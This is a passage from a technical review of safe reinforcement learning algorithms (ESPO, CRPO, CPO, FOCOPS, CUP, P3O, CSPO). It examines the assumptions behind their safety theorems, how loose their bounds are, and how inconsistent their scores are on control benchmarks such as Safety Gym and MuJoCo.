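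Gu, Shi and colleagues (2024), in *Enhancing Efficiency of Safe Reinforcement Learning via Sample Manipulation*, keep the three regimes and vary the number of samples per update. Their algorithm, Efficient Safe Policy Optimization (ESPO), uses X·(1+ζ⁺) samples when the gradients conflict inside the band and X·(1+ζ⁻) otherwise, where X is the default batch size, ζ⁺ ≥ 0 and ζ⁻ ≤ 0. They argue that a compromise between opposing gradients requires accurate estimates of both, while noisier estimates are enough when the gradients align.

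With X = 16,000, ζ⁺ = 0.1 and ζ⁻ = −0.3, a batch has 17,600 samples when the gradients conflict and 11,200 when they don't. Reward-only and cost-only updates count as free of conflict, so the batches also shrink when the policy is far over the cost limit. A smaller batch makes the estimate of J_C noisier, and that estimate determines which regime applies.

ESPO has two hyperparameters, ζ⁺ and ζ⁻, in addition to the two slack values and the gradient weights that PCRPO already needs. Optional schedules shrink the slacks and the ζ values during training by subtracting 1/T of the current value at each of T updates. If implemented as written, this leaves each value at about 37% of its starting size. The published pseudocode and the paper's description of it swap the two combination rules, projecting when the gradients agree and using the plain weighted sum when they conflict. The paper's earlier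 definition of the three regimes states the rules correctly.

### What the ESPO theorems cover

Theorem 4.1 gives ESPO the same 1/√T rate as CRPO for both reward and constraint violation, again for tabular softmax policies and natural gradient steps. Gu, Shi and colleagues say the theorem also covers PCRPO. The output policy is drawn at random from the training iterates, with probabilities proportional to the weight each update gave to reward. The proof sets h⁻ = 0 and makes h⁺ shrink as 1/√T, so the band lies at or above the limit.

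One step of the proof needs an assumption that the theorem does not state. The step writes the projected update as a multiple of g_R plus a multiple of g_C, and assumes that the multiples add up to at most 2. In the two-dimensional example, the multiples are 1 and 0.75. If the cost gradient were ten times as long, they would be 5.5 and 0.525. The assumption is true when the gradients have similar lengths, but the length of the cost gradient depends on the units of cost.

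Proposition 4.2 addresses oscillation by showing that, with exact cost estimates and suitable weights, once a policy's cost falls to d + h⁺ or below, it never exceeds that level again. To guarantee this, the proof may set w_C to 1, which leaves no weight on reward, although the proposition counts the resulting update among those that at least partly optimize reward. The experiments may not have adapted the weights, since the settings for one benchmark list a constant "grad-c" of 0.5, which is probably the weight on cost.

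Proposition 4.3, the argument for variable batches, assumes that estimation error falls linearly as the batch grows. Sampling error usually falls in proportion to one over the square root of the batch size, so each extra sample helps less than the one before. Varying the batch size still helps under this more realistic assumption. If errors matter twice as much in one update as in another, the best way to divide a fixed number of samples is to give the first update a batch about 1.6 times as large. ESPO's main settings make batches 1.6 to 2 times as large when the gradients conflict as when they don't.

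### ESPO's experiments

Gu, Shi and colleagues compared ESPO with CRPO and PCRPO on Safety-MuJoCo, a benchmark that the PCRPO paper introduced. Its costs cover the robot's speed and health. In OmniSafe, they compared ESPO with PCPO, CUP and PPO-Lagrangian on two speed-limit tasks. They used at least three random seeds. The table shows ESPO's settings and the number of samples it used.

| Task | Cost limit | h⁻ / h⁺ | ζ⁺ / ζ⁻ | ESPO samples | Baseline samples |
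|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reacher | 40 | −∞ / 0 | 0.1 / −0.3 | 5.7 million | 8 million |
| Walker2d | 40 | 0 / ∞ | 0 / −0.5 | 6.2 million | 8 million |
| HumanoidStandup | 1,400 | 0 / 300 | 0 / −0.5 | 5.1 million | 8 million |
| Hopper | 25 | −9 / 9 | 0.1 / −0.4 | 7.3 million | 10 million |
| Ant | 0.5 | −0.25 / 0.25 | 0.1 / −0.4 | 7.6 million | 10 million |

ESPO's slack values differ so much between tasks that it is hardly the same algorithm on each. It never takes a pure cost step on Walker2d, however high the cost, because the band there has no upper end, and it never takes a pure reward step on Reacher, where the band has no lower end. On Walker2d and HumanoidStandup, ζ⁺ is 0, so a conflict never increases the batch size above its default.

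Both papers plot their reward and cost results but don't tabulate final scores. According to Gu, Shi and colleagues, ESPO stayed within the limits and earned more reward than CRPO and PCRPO on Reacher and Walker2d, and about as much as PCRPO on HumanoidStandup. On Hopper, CUP and PPO-Lagrangian had trouble staying within the limit, while PCPO stayed within it but earned less reward.

Every run lasts a fixed number of updates, and ESPO saves samples by using smaller batches for most of them. The saving is less impressive than it looks, because a constant 30% cut in batch size would have used 5.6 million samples on Reacher, almost the same as ESPO's total. None of the ablations gives PCRPO a smaller constant batch, which would be a fair test. The closest ablation raised ζ⁺ from 0 to 0.2 on Walker2d. Reward improved, but training time rose from 58 to 67 minutes, compared with 71 for CRPO. The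 extra samples may have helped regardless of which updates ESPO used them for.

ESPO also took about half as long to train as CUP and PPO-Lagrangian on Hopper. Those two methods were set to run 40 update iterations per batch and ESPO was set to run 10, which could account for much of the difference.

On HumanoidStandup, the paper counts how often each kind of update occurred:

| Method | Reward only | Both | Cost only |
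|---|---|---|---|
| ESPO | 298 | 199 | 3 |
| CRPO | 178 | – | 322 |

With h⁻ = 0, ESPO makes its "both" updates when the estimated cost is between 1,400 and 1,700, which is at or above the limit. At least 202 of its 500 updates, or 40%, therefore started from a policy at or above the limit. The paper nevertheless cites the update counts as evidence that ESPO spends 99.4% of its updates optimizing reward inside the safe region. CRPO's 322 cost updates still outnumber ESPO's 202 updates at or above the limit, which suggests that combining the gradients kept the policy closer to the limit. The comparison also depends on CRPO's tolerance, which the settings tables omit.

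The rule for combining gradients doesn't require curvature information, but ESPO's OmniSafe settings include 15 conjugate gradient iterations and no clipping range. Runs with these settings use second-order steps, as do CRPO's own tests with TRPO, so they don't show how well the rule works with a first-order optimizer.

### Newer ways to combine or switch

Projection is one of several ways to find a direction that improves both objectives. The multiple gradient descent algorithm (MGDA), which Jean-Antoine Désidéri published in 2012, takes the shortest vector among all weighted averages of the gradients. For the gradients (1, 0) and (−1, 1), that vector is (0.2, 0.4), which improves both objectives at the same rate, 0.2. The user doesn't have to choose the weights.

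*Off-Policy Safe Reinforcement Learning with Constrained Optimistic Exploration* (2026) adapts MGDA to choose how an agent explores. It measures conflict between gradients with respect to the action instead of the network parameters, and includes the policy's covariance matrix in the inner product. It explores using an upper confidence bound on the reward return and a lower confidence bound on the cost return, so it needs these bounds as well as average estimates. *Boundary-Seeking Policy Gradient for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) uses gradients with respect to the network parameters and also targets conflict near an active constraint. Its cost gradient points towards higher cost, so the reward and cost gradients conflict when their inner product is positive.

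A method can also switch between reward and cost gradients separately in each state. CRPO and PCRPO choose which gradients to use based on the average cost of the whole policy, so a violation in one part of the environment can stop progress everywhere else. *Discrete GCBF Proximal Policy Optimization for Multi-agent Safe Optimal Control* (2025) removes the task objective from the gradient only in states where the policy fails a constraint, and adds a constraint term with its own weight. This weight controls the tradeoff between safety and task performance, so the method varies it on a schedule. The paper reports that the projection improves performance, but the conditions of the theorem behind it are not guaranteed to hold.

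*Efficient Policy Optimization in Robust Constrained MDPs with Iteration Complexity Guarantees* (2025) changes the switching point for problems where the limit has to hold in the worst of several possible environments. It minimizes an objective instead of maximizing a reward, and switches to reducing cost only when the excess over the limit is larger than the objective divided by a factor M (λ in the paper). In the two-action problem, with 1 − p as the objective, the balance point is p ≈ 0.455 for M = 10 and p ≈ 0.406 for M = 100. A larger M brings the policy closer to the limit and makes the rule more like CRPO's, but the paper's guarantee on the objective disappears as M goes to infinity.

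Two papers on distributed optimization, where many clients hold separate data and jointly train one model under constraints, address problems that also arise in switching methods for control. *First-Order Softmax Weighted Switching Gradient Method for Distributed Stochastic Minimax Optimization* (2026) replaces the single worst client with a weighted combination that gives more weight to clients with larger violations. The same idea could apply to CRPO with several costs, where each cost step picks one violated limit. *Variance Reduction for Stochastic Switching in Functionally Constrained Federated Optimization* (2026) adds a running estimate of the constraint to steady the switching decision, which noisy measurements make noisy. ESPO's smaller batches would make such an estimate more useful.

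### Guarantees for the final policy

The theorems for CRPO and ESPO apply to a policy drawn at random from those produced during training, but users normally deploy the last one. *Last-Iterate Guarantees for Online Reinforcement Learning in Structured Constrained MDPs* (2026) therefore calls convergence of the final policy the natural goal for theory. That paper, *Learning Deterministic Policies with Policy Gradients in Constrained Markov Decision Processes* (2025), and Lu and colleagues all prove such convergence for primal-dual methods with regularization, which adds terms that damp oscillations in the policy and multiplier.

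These proofs do not apply to switching because it has no multiplier to regularize. Projection can make the policy converge, but as the two-action example showed, the resulting policy may exceed the limit. Gu, Shi and colleagues use the random draw only in their analysis. Their implementation returns the final policy, which Theorem 4.1 does not cover.

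## Which safety guarantees survive the simplifications

The theorems for ESPO, CPO, FOCOPS, CUP, P3O, CSPO and CRPO describe idealized updates, and the algorithms that people run depart from them in some way. How much a departure matters depends on the kind of safety one wants.

### Four kinds of promise

A claim that a method is safe can mean any of these:

- The policy that training returns has a cost return within the limit.
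- Every policy that the agent runs during training has a cost return within the limit.
- The average episode under a policy stays within the limit, though single episodes may not.
- Every episode, or every state that the agent visits, is safe.

A CMDP limits the average cost per episode, so even an exact solution doesn't guarantee that every episode is safe. If costs are never negative and average 25 per episode, as many as a tenth of the episodes could still have a cost of 250 or more. A limit of zero is the exception, because nonnegative costs can average zero only if almost every episode has zero cost.

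Discounting weakens the guarantee further, because the theorems apply to the discounted sum of costs, while benchmarks usually report the plain sum per episode. If a robot incurs a cost of 1 at each of the last 500 steps of a 1,000-step episode, the plain sum is 500, but the discounted sum with γ = 0.99 is only 0.65.

Researchers have used other tools to make individual states safe. Xu and colleagues mention that a safety layer added to the policy network can enforce constraints in each state. Achiam and colleagues describe a driving system in which the network learns only what to aim for, while a separate planner chooses the trajectory and enforces the safety rules.

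Milosevic and colleagues call safety throughout training "safe exploration" and safety of the final policy "safe convergence". They say the dominant approach to safe exploration learns a model of the environment, which can give strong guarantees. Safe convergence is enough when training happens in simulation, where a violation harms nobody. They describe their method, C3PO, as strictly feasible during training, but in their results they report that it was feasible for most iterations, and on two of the eight tasks even the final cost was over the limit.

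Measurements of safety during training also depend on when counting starts. Belouadah and colleagues count the epochs in which the average episode cost exceeds the limit, but only after the first 30% of training. This is reasonable for studying oscillation around the limit, but for a real robot it would leave out the period when the agent has learned the least about what is dangerous.

### What the worst-case bound permits

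CPO's bound concerns every policy during training. It allows an update to exceed the limit by √(2δ)·γ·ε_C/(1−γ)². Suppose each step costs between 0 and 1, γ = 0.99, δ = 0.02 and ε_C = 0.1. The permitted excess is

0.2 × 0.99 × 0.1 / 0.01² = 198.

No policy can have a discounted cost above 1/(1−γ) = 100, so the bound excludes no possible cost. The value of ε_C is not especially pessimistic, because raising the probability of a single unit of cost by 10 percentage points in one state is enough to produce it.

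Much of the looseness comes from one step of the proof. The surrogate errs because the new policy visits different states from the old one. Its error is at most ε_C/(1−γ) times the distance between the two state distributions,

Σ_s |ρ_π′(s) − ρ_π(s)|.

The proof bounds this distance by √(2δ)·γ/(1−γ), which is 19.8 here, but the distance between two probability distributions can never exceed 2. Using 2 as the bound reduces the permitted excess from 198 to 20.

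An excess of 20 is still large next to a typical limit of 25, and nobody knows ε_C before the update. At γ = 0.99, the cap of 2 gives a tighter bound than δ does whenever δ is above about 0.0002. Trust regions are ordinarily larger than that, so they help the guarantee only by keeping ε_C small. They limit only the average KL divergence, so they do not do this reliably, and the policy can still change completely in a state the agent rarely visits.

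The hazard example from the section on CUP shows how far the bound can be from the actual error. A robot's new policy raises both its chance of entering a hazardous area and its chance of hitting something inside from 0.1 to 0.5. Suppose the robot then moves on to a harmless area and stays there. With γ = 0.99, the surrogate predicts a cost of 0.089, while the true cost is 0.248. If the cost limit is 0.089, the new policy exceeds it by about 0.16. The average KL divergence is 0.0056, because the robot spends most of its time in the harmless area, where the two policies are the same, and ε_C is 0.4. With these values, CPO's bound on the excess is about 420, or 80 with the cap.

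CUP's bound also grows with the number of states. The permitted excess is 9.9 with one state and passes 100 at 11 states when γ = 0.99, λ_GAE = 0.95, the KL divergence is 0.02, the temporal-difference error ξ_C is 0.1 and the margin coefficient β is 1. A robot's joint angles and speeds vary continuously, so it has infinitely many states and the bound places no limit on the excess. Setting λ_GAE to zero, where Yang and colleagues' result reduces to CPO's, removes the number of states from the formula but brings back CPO's loose bound. The number of states enters through a distance between state distributions, so capping that distance at 2 could remove the number of states here too.

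Defenders of such bounds can reply that they are meant to justify the form of the update. Achiam and colleagues write that the bound "justifies using the approximation as a surrogate". The bound shrinks to zero as the new policy approaches the old one, and it shows that the divergence between policies is sensible to control. They say that researchers before them had chosen this kind of trust region on heuristic grounds.

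This is a good reason to use the surrogate with small steps, but it gives no figure that an engineer could rely on. The stricter update in the CPO paper does guarantee feasibility, but it can require very small steps. With γ = 0.99 and ε_C fixed at 0.1, its safety margin is about 1,400 times the square root of the KL divergence. A policy with 10 units of slack could then move by a KL divergence of at most 0.00005, unless the surrogate predicted a fall in cost. The penalty on the reward side can prevent movement altogether. In the two-action problem at p = 0.3, with the same values, raising p increases the penalty about 22 times as fast as it increases the reward surrogate. The best step is therefore to leave the policy unchanged, which keeps it within the limit but prevents the agent from learning.

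### Sampled estimates

The bounds for CPO, FOCOPS and CUP assume that expected costs and advantages are known. When these are estimated from a finite batch, a policy can satisfy the constraint on the estimated cost and still violate it on the true expected cost.

If an episode's discounted cost is known only to lie between 0 and 100, Hoeffding's inequality requires about 18,400 independent episodes to guarantee with 95% confidence that the measured average is within 1 of the true one. Having the same confidence in all of 500 batches at once requires about 49,500 episodes per batch. CSPO's experiments use 20 episodes of 1,000 steps per epoch. Smaller batches can work well because costs usually vary less than the worst case allows, but they don't come with this guarantee.

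The calculation also assumes that the policy was fixed before the data were collected. But each update uses the same batch to choose the new policy and to estimate its cost. The optimizer therefore tends to favour changes whose cost the batch underestimates, and the error doesn't average out over updates.

CRPO's theorem explicitly includes estimation error, but it requires many corrections to the value estimates before every policy step. CSPO also depends on the data because it divides by the squared length of the cost gradient. Belouadah and colleagues acknowledge that this gradient may be noisy when costs are sparse or discontinuous.

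The remaining guarantee is statistical and applies to the trained policy. One can freeze that policy, run it on fresh episodes and compute a confidence interval for its average cost. This works for any training method and requires no theorem about it. The guarantee does not cover safety during training, and it holds only for the environment used in the test.

### The old policy's states

In their first proposition about P3O, Zhang and colleagues show that a constrained update improves reward and satisfies the limit exactly. The update averages advantages over the states that the new policy will visit, so the result follows directly from Kakade and Langford's identity. Because no algorithm has data from those states in advance, P3O uses the old policy's states instead. The limit is then no longer guaranteed to hold exactly, but only up to an error of order κm√δ, and this bound has the same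 weakness as CPO's.

A weaker guarantee holds if training reaches a policy that further updates don't change. At the current policy, the surrogate and the true cost have the same value and the same slope. So if an exact constrained update returns the policy it started from, that policy satisfies the cost limit, and no small change improves reward to first order without breaking the limit. The surrogate's errors therefore affect the updates along the way, but not which policies training can stop at. The theorems for FOCOPS, CUP and P3O each cover a single update, and none proves that training reaches such a policy.

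### Networks that cannot represent every policy

CPO's bound still holds under this simplification, however small the network is, because Achiam and colleagues prove it for any set of policies that contains the current one.

FOCOPS loses it, because the bound applies to the ideal target π*, not to the network trained to match it. A weaker bound follows from Pinsker's inequality. If the average KL divergence between the network and the target is e, the surrogate cost can rise by at most

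√(2e)·max|A_C|/(1−γ).

With e = 0.001, γ = 0.99 and cost advantages no larger than 1, this is about 4.5, so even a close fit can use up a noticeable part of a limit of 25. Zhang and colleagues do not include this error in their guarantee.

For P3O, using a network that cannot represent every policy affects exactness, the property that a finite penalty factor gives the same solutions as the constraint. If every policy is available, the surrogate problem is linear in the action probabilities. The original problem also becomes linear if one describes a policy by how often it reaches each state and takes each action there, as Milosevic and colleagues do. Linear problems have no duality gap, meaning that with the right Lagrange multiplier on cost, the Lagrangian problem has the same optimal value as the constrained one. A hinge penalty is then exact if its factor is larger than that multiplier.

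A small example shows how a network can create a gap. An agent acts twice, and each risky action has a cost of 0.5. The agent earns a reward of 1 only if both actions are risky. The limit on expected cost is 0.4, and there is no discounting.

A policy that can react to its first action starts with the risky action with probability 0.4, then repeats whichever action it took. Its expected reward and cost are both 0.4, which is the best possible.

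Now suppose the network is too simple to distinguish the two steps and uses the same probability p throughout. The expected reward is p² and the expected cost is p, so the best feasible choice is p = 0.4, with a reward of only 0.16. The Lagrange multiplier at this point is the slope of the reward, 2p = 0.8. But consider the priced problem,

maximize p² − ν(p − 0.4).

For any multiplier ν, the best p is either 0 or 1. The lowest dual value is 0.4, at ν = 1, while the optimal value of the constrained problem is 0.16, so the duality gap is 0.24. No multiplier makes p = 0.4 the best answer, so a Lagrangian method that always finds the best policy for its current multiplier would jump between p = 0 and p = 1.

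The hinge penalty also fails when its factor κ meets the condition in the P3O theorem. A factor of κ = 0.9 exceeds the multiplier of 0.8, yet in the penalized problem a policy that always takes the risky action (p = 1) scores 1 − 0.9 × 0.6 = 0.46, while p = 0.4 scores 0.16.

The penalty is still locally exact. With κ = 0.9, small steps from a policy below the limit stop at 0.4, while a policy that starts above 0.45 climbs to 1. Raising κ above 1.4 restores global exactness in this example, but one cannot infer that threshold from the multiplier. There is no gap if the network can distinguish the two steps.

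The gap arises because the network cannot represent every policy. If it could, rewriting the problem in terms of its parameters would leave the best policies unchanged, even though the relationship between parameters and probabilities is nonlinear. Gradient descent might still get stuck before reaching those policies.

### Clipping in place of a KL limit

CPO's bound requires an average KL divergence of at most δ. Clipping does not enforce this limit because probability ratios can still move outside the range from 1−ε to 1+ε, so the bound no longer applies.

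The guarantee would apply if every ratio stayed in the band, for every action in every state. The total variation distance would then be at most ε/2 everywhere, which is 0.1 for ε = 0.2, the same figure that Pinsker's inequality gives for δ = 0.02. The permitted excess for ε_C = 0.1 would again be 198, or 20 with the cap. The condition is stronger than a trust region in one respect, because it also covers rarely visited states. But an algorithm can measure ratios only in the states it has sampled, so it cannot confirm that the condition holds.

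The clipped cost estimate used by P3O, C3PO and CSPO is never below the unclipped one, so if the clipped estimate is within the limit, the surrogate constraint also holds on that batch. The new policy may satisfy the surrogate constraint even when the clipped estimate is above the limit.

Neither P3O's two theorems nor Belouadah and colleagues' main convergence analysis covers the clipped losses that the algorithms minimize.

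### Multipliers from a simple rule

The FOCOPS target satisfies the surrogate constraint when λ and ν are exact, but it may not when λ is constant and ν depends on past costs. In the two-action problem, starting from p = 0.3, the first target was 0.455, above the limit of 0.4.

A wrong multiplier makes the surrogate cost of the FOCOPS target too high or too low, but the target still solves a constrained problem, though not the intended one. It has the highest surrogate reward among all policies whose surrogate cost and KL divergence are no greater than its own, because any policy with more reward and no more of either would have scored better in the penalized problem. The target p = 0.455 is therefore the best answer for a cost limit of 0.455.

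The PPO-Lagrangian update rule for ν also limits the average cost over training. It raises ν by at least α times the excess in each batch, counting slack as a negative excess. Adding this up over K batches gives

average excess ≤ (final ν − initial ν)/(αK).

With α = 0.01, an initial ν of 0, a final ν of 2 and 500 batches, the average measured cost exceeded the limit by at most 0.4. This bound follows from arithmetic and concerns only the measured costs, so it holds for neural networks, clipped losses and any number of gradient steps. It applies to PPO-Lagrangian, CUP and CSPO, which put no upper cap on ν, and to FOCOPS as long as ν never reaches its cap.

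The inequality does not guarantee that each policy is safe, because batches with costs below the limit can offset batches above it. It also does not stop ν from growing. If the agent cannot reduce its cost, ν keeps rising, and the inequality can hold even while the violation persists.

P3O has no such inequality because its κ does not accumulate past violations. In the fixed-κ version, the policy can stay over the limit indefinitely if κ is too small.

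### A few gradient steps per batch

The theorems assume that each update finds the best policy for its objective, but a first-order method stops after a few passes over the data. The claims about reward improvement may therefore fail. The cost bound still holds if the new policy satisfies the surrogate constraint and lies inside the trust region, because its proof does not depend on how the algorithm found the policy.

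CPO's line search accepts a step only if the KL divergence and the surrogate cost, both computed on the sampled data, are within their limits. FOCOPS and P3O check the KL divergence but not whether the surrogate cost is within its limit, and they keep the gradient step that crosses the KL threshold. They could compute the surrogate cost from the same batch and shrink or reject a step that fails either check, without needing the Fisher matrix. This would restore the conditions of the CPO bound, apart from sampling error, but would not tighten the bound.

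CSPO's 1/T result describes progress on the loss over the steps within a batch, with ν held constant. A small gradient may mean only that the reward and cost terms nearly cancel, so the policy can be nearly stationary and still exceed the cost limit.

Belouadah and colleagues' broader analysis includes feasibility. In it, training adjusts both the policy and ν, and reaches a point where the surrogate excess is at most a chosen error. The bound on the number of steps grows steeply with the largest permitted weight on the squared penalty. If that weight dominates the other constants in the bound, doubling it multiplies the bound by 32.

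Even at such a point, the reward may be poor. In the two-step problem with the simple network, the policy with p = 0 is completely safe but gets no reward. It still satisfies the first-order conditions, because the reward p² has zero slope there.

CRPO takes only one policy step per estimate by design, so its theorem already accounts for this. However, its experiments use TRPO steps, which the theorem doesn't cover. Xu and colleagues argue that their result implies a similar one for TRPO, because TRPO is a natural gradient method with an adaptive step size. This needs more proof, because their argument sums over steps that are equal within a run and smaller in longer runs, then picks uniformly among the eligible policies. TRPO's steps vary in size within a run, and with a fixed KL radius they need not be smaller in longer runs.

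CRPO's bound on the cost of each eligible policy holds whichever optimizer produced the policy, because the switching test does not depend on the simplifications. The bound does not cover the last policy in training unless the algorithm tests that policy too.

### The guarantees side by side

The table describes the cost return, so even a perfect guarantee in it would apply only to the average episode. "Average-cost inequality" means the inequality that follows from the multiplier rule.

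| Method | What the theorem establishes | Main assumptions | What remains in practice |
|---|---|---|---|
| CPO | Each update exceeds the limit by a bounded amount | Exact expectations; surrogate constraint and KL limit both hold | A check on sampled surrogates; the bound is usually too loose to use |
| FOCOPS | CPO's bound for the ideal target | Feasible current policy; exact λ and ν | A target that is optimal for its own cost; the average-cost inequality while ν is below its cap |
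| CUP | A similar bound that covers GAE | Finitely many states; exact projection; a suitable β | The average-cost inequality; no bound in continuous spaces |
| P3O | The hinge and the constraint have the same solutions | No duality gap; κ above every multiplier; the new policy's states | Local exactness at best; a clipped estimate within the limit implies that the surrogate is too |
| C3PO | The hinge and the cap on the barrier divergence have the same solutions | Feasible start; predicted rise in cost; large κ; unclipped surrogate | The same implication as for P3O, with an earlier threshold |
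| CSPO | Training approaches a nearly feasible stationary point of the surrogate problem | Smooth functions; bounded ν and ω; some strictly feasible policy | The average-cost inequality and an immediate correction that often shortens violations |
| CRPO | A random eligible policy approaches the best feasible one | Tabular policy or very wide network; natural gradient steps; accurate estimates | Each eligible policy passed a noisy test at d + η |
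| ESPO | A random training policy approaches the best feasible one | Tabular policy; natural gradient steps; limited projection weights | A noisy cost test chooses each update; the returned policy has no guarantee |

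## How the methods compare on control benchmarks and robots

The theoretical guarantees for the practical algorithms are too loose to decide between methods, so the choice has to rest on experiments. Most scores so far come from the inventors of one of the methods, who tuned their own algorithm and also ran the others. The same baseline can score very differently when another team runs it.

### Humanoid in two papers

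The CUP paper repeated several tasks from the FOCOPS paper with nearly the same cost limits. The table gives average reward, then average cost, for Humanoid (limit about 20) and Humanoid-Circle (limit 50).

| Method | Humanoid, FOCOPS paper | Humanoid, CUP paper | Circle, FOCOPS paper | Circle, CUP paper |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FOCOPS | 4,530 / 18.6 | 543 / 20.0 | 1,106 / 49.9 | 713 / 47.7 |
| CPO | 3,953 / 15.8 | 327 / 26.1 | 671 / 47.9 | 238 / 43.6 |
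| TRPO-Lagrangian | 4,062 / 19.2 | 308 / 18.2 | 698 / 49.6 | 384 / 53.8 |
| PPO-Lagrangian | 471 / 18.9 | 322 / 22.9 | 1,025 / 50.3 | 243 / 41.2 |

On Humanoid, FOCOPS earned about an eighth as much reward in the CUP paper as in an earlier paper, while PPO-Lagrangian earned a third less. CPO earned eight times as much as PPO-Lagrangian in the earlier paper, but about the same in the CUP paper.

Much of the gap in reward depends on whether the robot fell. The standard Humanoid task gives 5 points for each step the robot stays upright, and an episode ends when it falls or after 1,000 steps. A reward of 4,530 therefore means the robot stayed upright for roughly 900 steps, and a reward of 543 means roughly 100. The score mostly measures balance, which has little to do with how an algorithm handles a cost limit.

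According to their appendix, Yang and colleagues ran the official FOCOPS code with its published temperature, trust-region radius and multiplier cap, so those settings do not explain the drop. Shorter training is a more likely cause. Their runs lasted 500 iterations of 5,000 interactions, or 2.5 million in total, while the original FOCOPS runs on Humanoid-Circle lasted 10 million interactions, with the same circle and safe zone. Their averaging may also matter, because the caption describes the scores as averages over "the last 500 iterations", which would include the untrained policy if a run had only 500.

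The same appendix lists a temperature for CUP but no clipping range. This suggests that CUP's published scores came from the version with a KL penalty, not the one with PPO's clipped loss.

### Tasks that share a name

Scores for "HalfCheetah" or "Ant" can also differ because the same name can refer to different tasks. In the FOCOPS paper, cost is the robot's speed, and the limit on HalfCheetah is 152. FOCOPS scored 1,612 on this task over 1,000 steps. The reward is forward speed minus a small penalty for large actions, so the robot must have averaged at least 1.6 metres per second. Its undiscounted cost over an episode would then be above 1,600, so the limit of 152 must apply to a discounted sum. With γ = 0.99, discounting gives 1,000 steps about the same total weight as 100 undiscounted steps, so the limit holds the robot to an average of about 1.5 metres per second.

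In the newer speed-limit tasks, an agent incurs a cost of 1 for each step above a set speed, which is 3.21 metres per second for HalfCheetah and 2.62 for Ant (Coursey, Diaz-Gonzalez and colleagues, 2026, *Safe Continual Reinforcement Learning in Non-stationary Environments*). A HalfCheetah that obeys this rule can earn a reward of about 3,200 in 1,000 steps, twice what the older limit permits. FOCOPS's score of 2,871 on the newer task is therefore not an improvement on its earlier 1,612.

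Results agree better when the task, the limit and the training length all match. Milosevic and colleagues, who invented C-TRPO, and Belouadah and colleagues, who re-ran it, both trained it for 10 million steps on six of the same Safety Gymnasium tasks with a limit of 25. The rewards differ by about 5% or less on five of the tasks, and both are close to zero on the sixth, CarButton. The re-run's costs are 0.8 to 5.5 higher on all six tasks.

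P3O's results were less consistent. On Hopper, it had a reward of 1,633 at a cost of 14.6 in the C3PO paper, but a reward of 1,255 at a cost of 24.4 in the re-run. This may be because OmniSafe's version of P3O, which Belouadah and colleagues used, has a different loss from the published one.

### Reward earned by exceeding the limit

In the two-action example, a policy with p = 0.45 earns 12.5% more than the best feasible policy, but only because it exceeds the limit of 0.4 by 12.5%. Published tables also include policies that earn more this way, but the violation is harder to see there.

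Yang and colleagues give final Safety Gym scores for ten seeds in an appendix, and their main text shows only learning curves. Each cell gives reward, then cost, and the cost limit is 25.

| Task | CPO | TRPO-Lagrangian | PPO-Lagrangian | FOCOPS | CUP |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PointGoal | 21.3 / 39.0 | 19.2 / 28.2 | 16.2 / 21.8 | 12.5 / 34.7 | 23.7 / 24.7 |
| PointButton | 17.7 / 69.6 | 5.4 / 25.2 | 4.7 / 30.4 | 8.4 / 18.6 | 19.5 / 26.7 |
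| CarGoal | 33.0 / 30.5 | 17.8 / 23.0 | 19.9 / 29.6 | 17.7 / 25.5 | 27.4 / 30.8 |
| CarButton | 5.8 / 93.9 | 0.5 / 23.2 | 0.4 / 16.2 | 9.5 / 19.6 | 12.1 / 29.4 |

Yang and colleagues conclude that CUP significantly outperforms every baseline except on CarGoal. Their conclusion holds for reward, but CUP exceeded the cost limit on three of the four tasks. Among methods that met the limit, CUP had the highest reward only on PointGoal. FOCOPS had the highest on both button tasks, and TRPO-Lagrangian had the highest on CarGoal.

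The appendix text also gives CUP's reward on PointButton as 21.27 "within the safety region", but the appendix table lists a reward of 19.52 at a cost of 26.67. CPO's reported reward on CarGoal has a spread of exactly zero, which is very unlikely across ten independent runs.

With a strict cutoff at the limit, noise can determine how methods rank. In the re-runs by Belouadah and colleagues, PPO-Lagrangian finished Humanoid at a cost of 25.49, with a confidence interval of ±0.7. Their rule counts this as a violation of the limit of 25, though the true average cost could easily be below 25. A fairer comparison would train each method at several limits and compare rewards at equal measured cost.

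### The 2026 re-runs of older methods

Belouadah and colleagues ran 11 older methods in one library, with the same network size, discount factor and training length. This removes many of the differences in setup between papers, but they were promoting a competing method, CSPO. Their comparison does not include CRPO.

The table gives reward, then cost, for three of the nine tasks, again with a limit of 25.

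| Task | PPO-Lagrangian | CPO | FOCOPS |
|---|---|---|---|
| Humanoid | 6,415 / 25.5 | 6,213 / 18.3 | 5,296 / 26.7 |
| CarGoal | 27.7 / 26.8 | 26.7 / 27.4 | 20.8 / 31.0 |
| PointGoal | 21.8 / 22.0 | 22.6 / 26.9 | 15.6 / 30.8 |

FOCOPS had the lowest reward and the highest cost on all three, although it was designed to improve on the other two. But on HalfCheetah, it earned 56% more reward than PPO-Lagrangian at a lower cost. CUP earned less reward than PPO-Lagrangian on Ant and PointButton and exceeded the cost limit on both. P3O earned twice as much reward as PPO-Lagrangian on Hopper and met the limit, but the size of that lead is very uncertain because PPO-Lagrangian's reward there was 607 ± 475.

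These scores are interquartile means over the last 100 of 500 epochs, so they can leave out occasional large violations. If a policy has a cost of 24 in 80% of epochs and 60 in the rest, its average cost is 31.2, but its interquartile mean over the epochs is 24, which is under the limit.

The methods compare differently on violations during training. The next table shows the average number of epochs in which each method exceeded the limit, counted over the 350 epochs that follow the first 30% of training.

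| Task | PPO-Lagrangian | FOCOPS | CUP |
|---|---|---|---|
| PointGoal | 112 | 215 | 98 |
| PointButton | 83 | 130 | 126 |
| CarGoal | 141 | 201 | 118 |
| CarButton | 214 | 210 | 161 |
| Ant | 122 | 150 | 125 |
| Humanoid | 140 | 79 | 36 |
| HalfCheetah | 110 | 117 | 90 |
| Hopper | 83 | 111 | 91 |
| Swimmer | 28 | 50 | 94 |

CUP exceeded the cost limit less often than FOCOPS on every task except Swimmer. On Humanoid, CUP exceeded it in 36 epochs, compared with 101 for CSPO. FOCOPS had far fewer violations than PPO-Lagrangian on Humanoid but finished with a higher cost, so both measures are needed to compare the methods.

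Individual runs can also differ greatly from the average. CUP averages 98 violations on PointGoal with a standard deviation of 109, so some runs must have stayed under the limit nearly all the time while others exceeded it for much of training.

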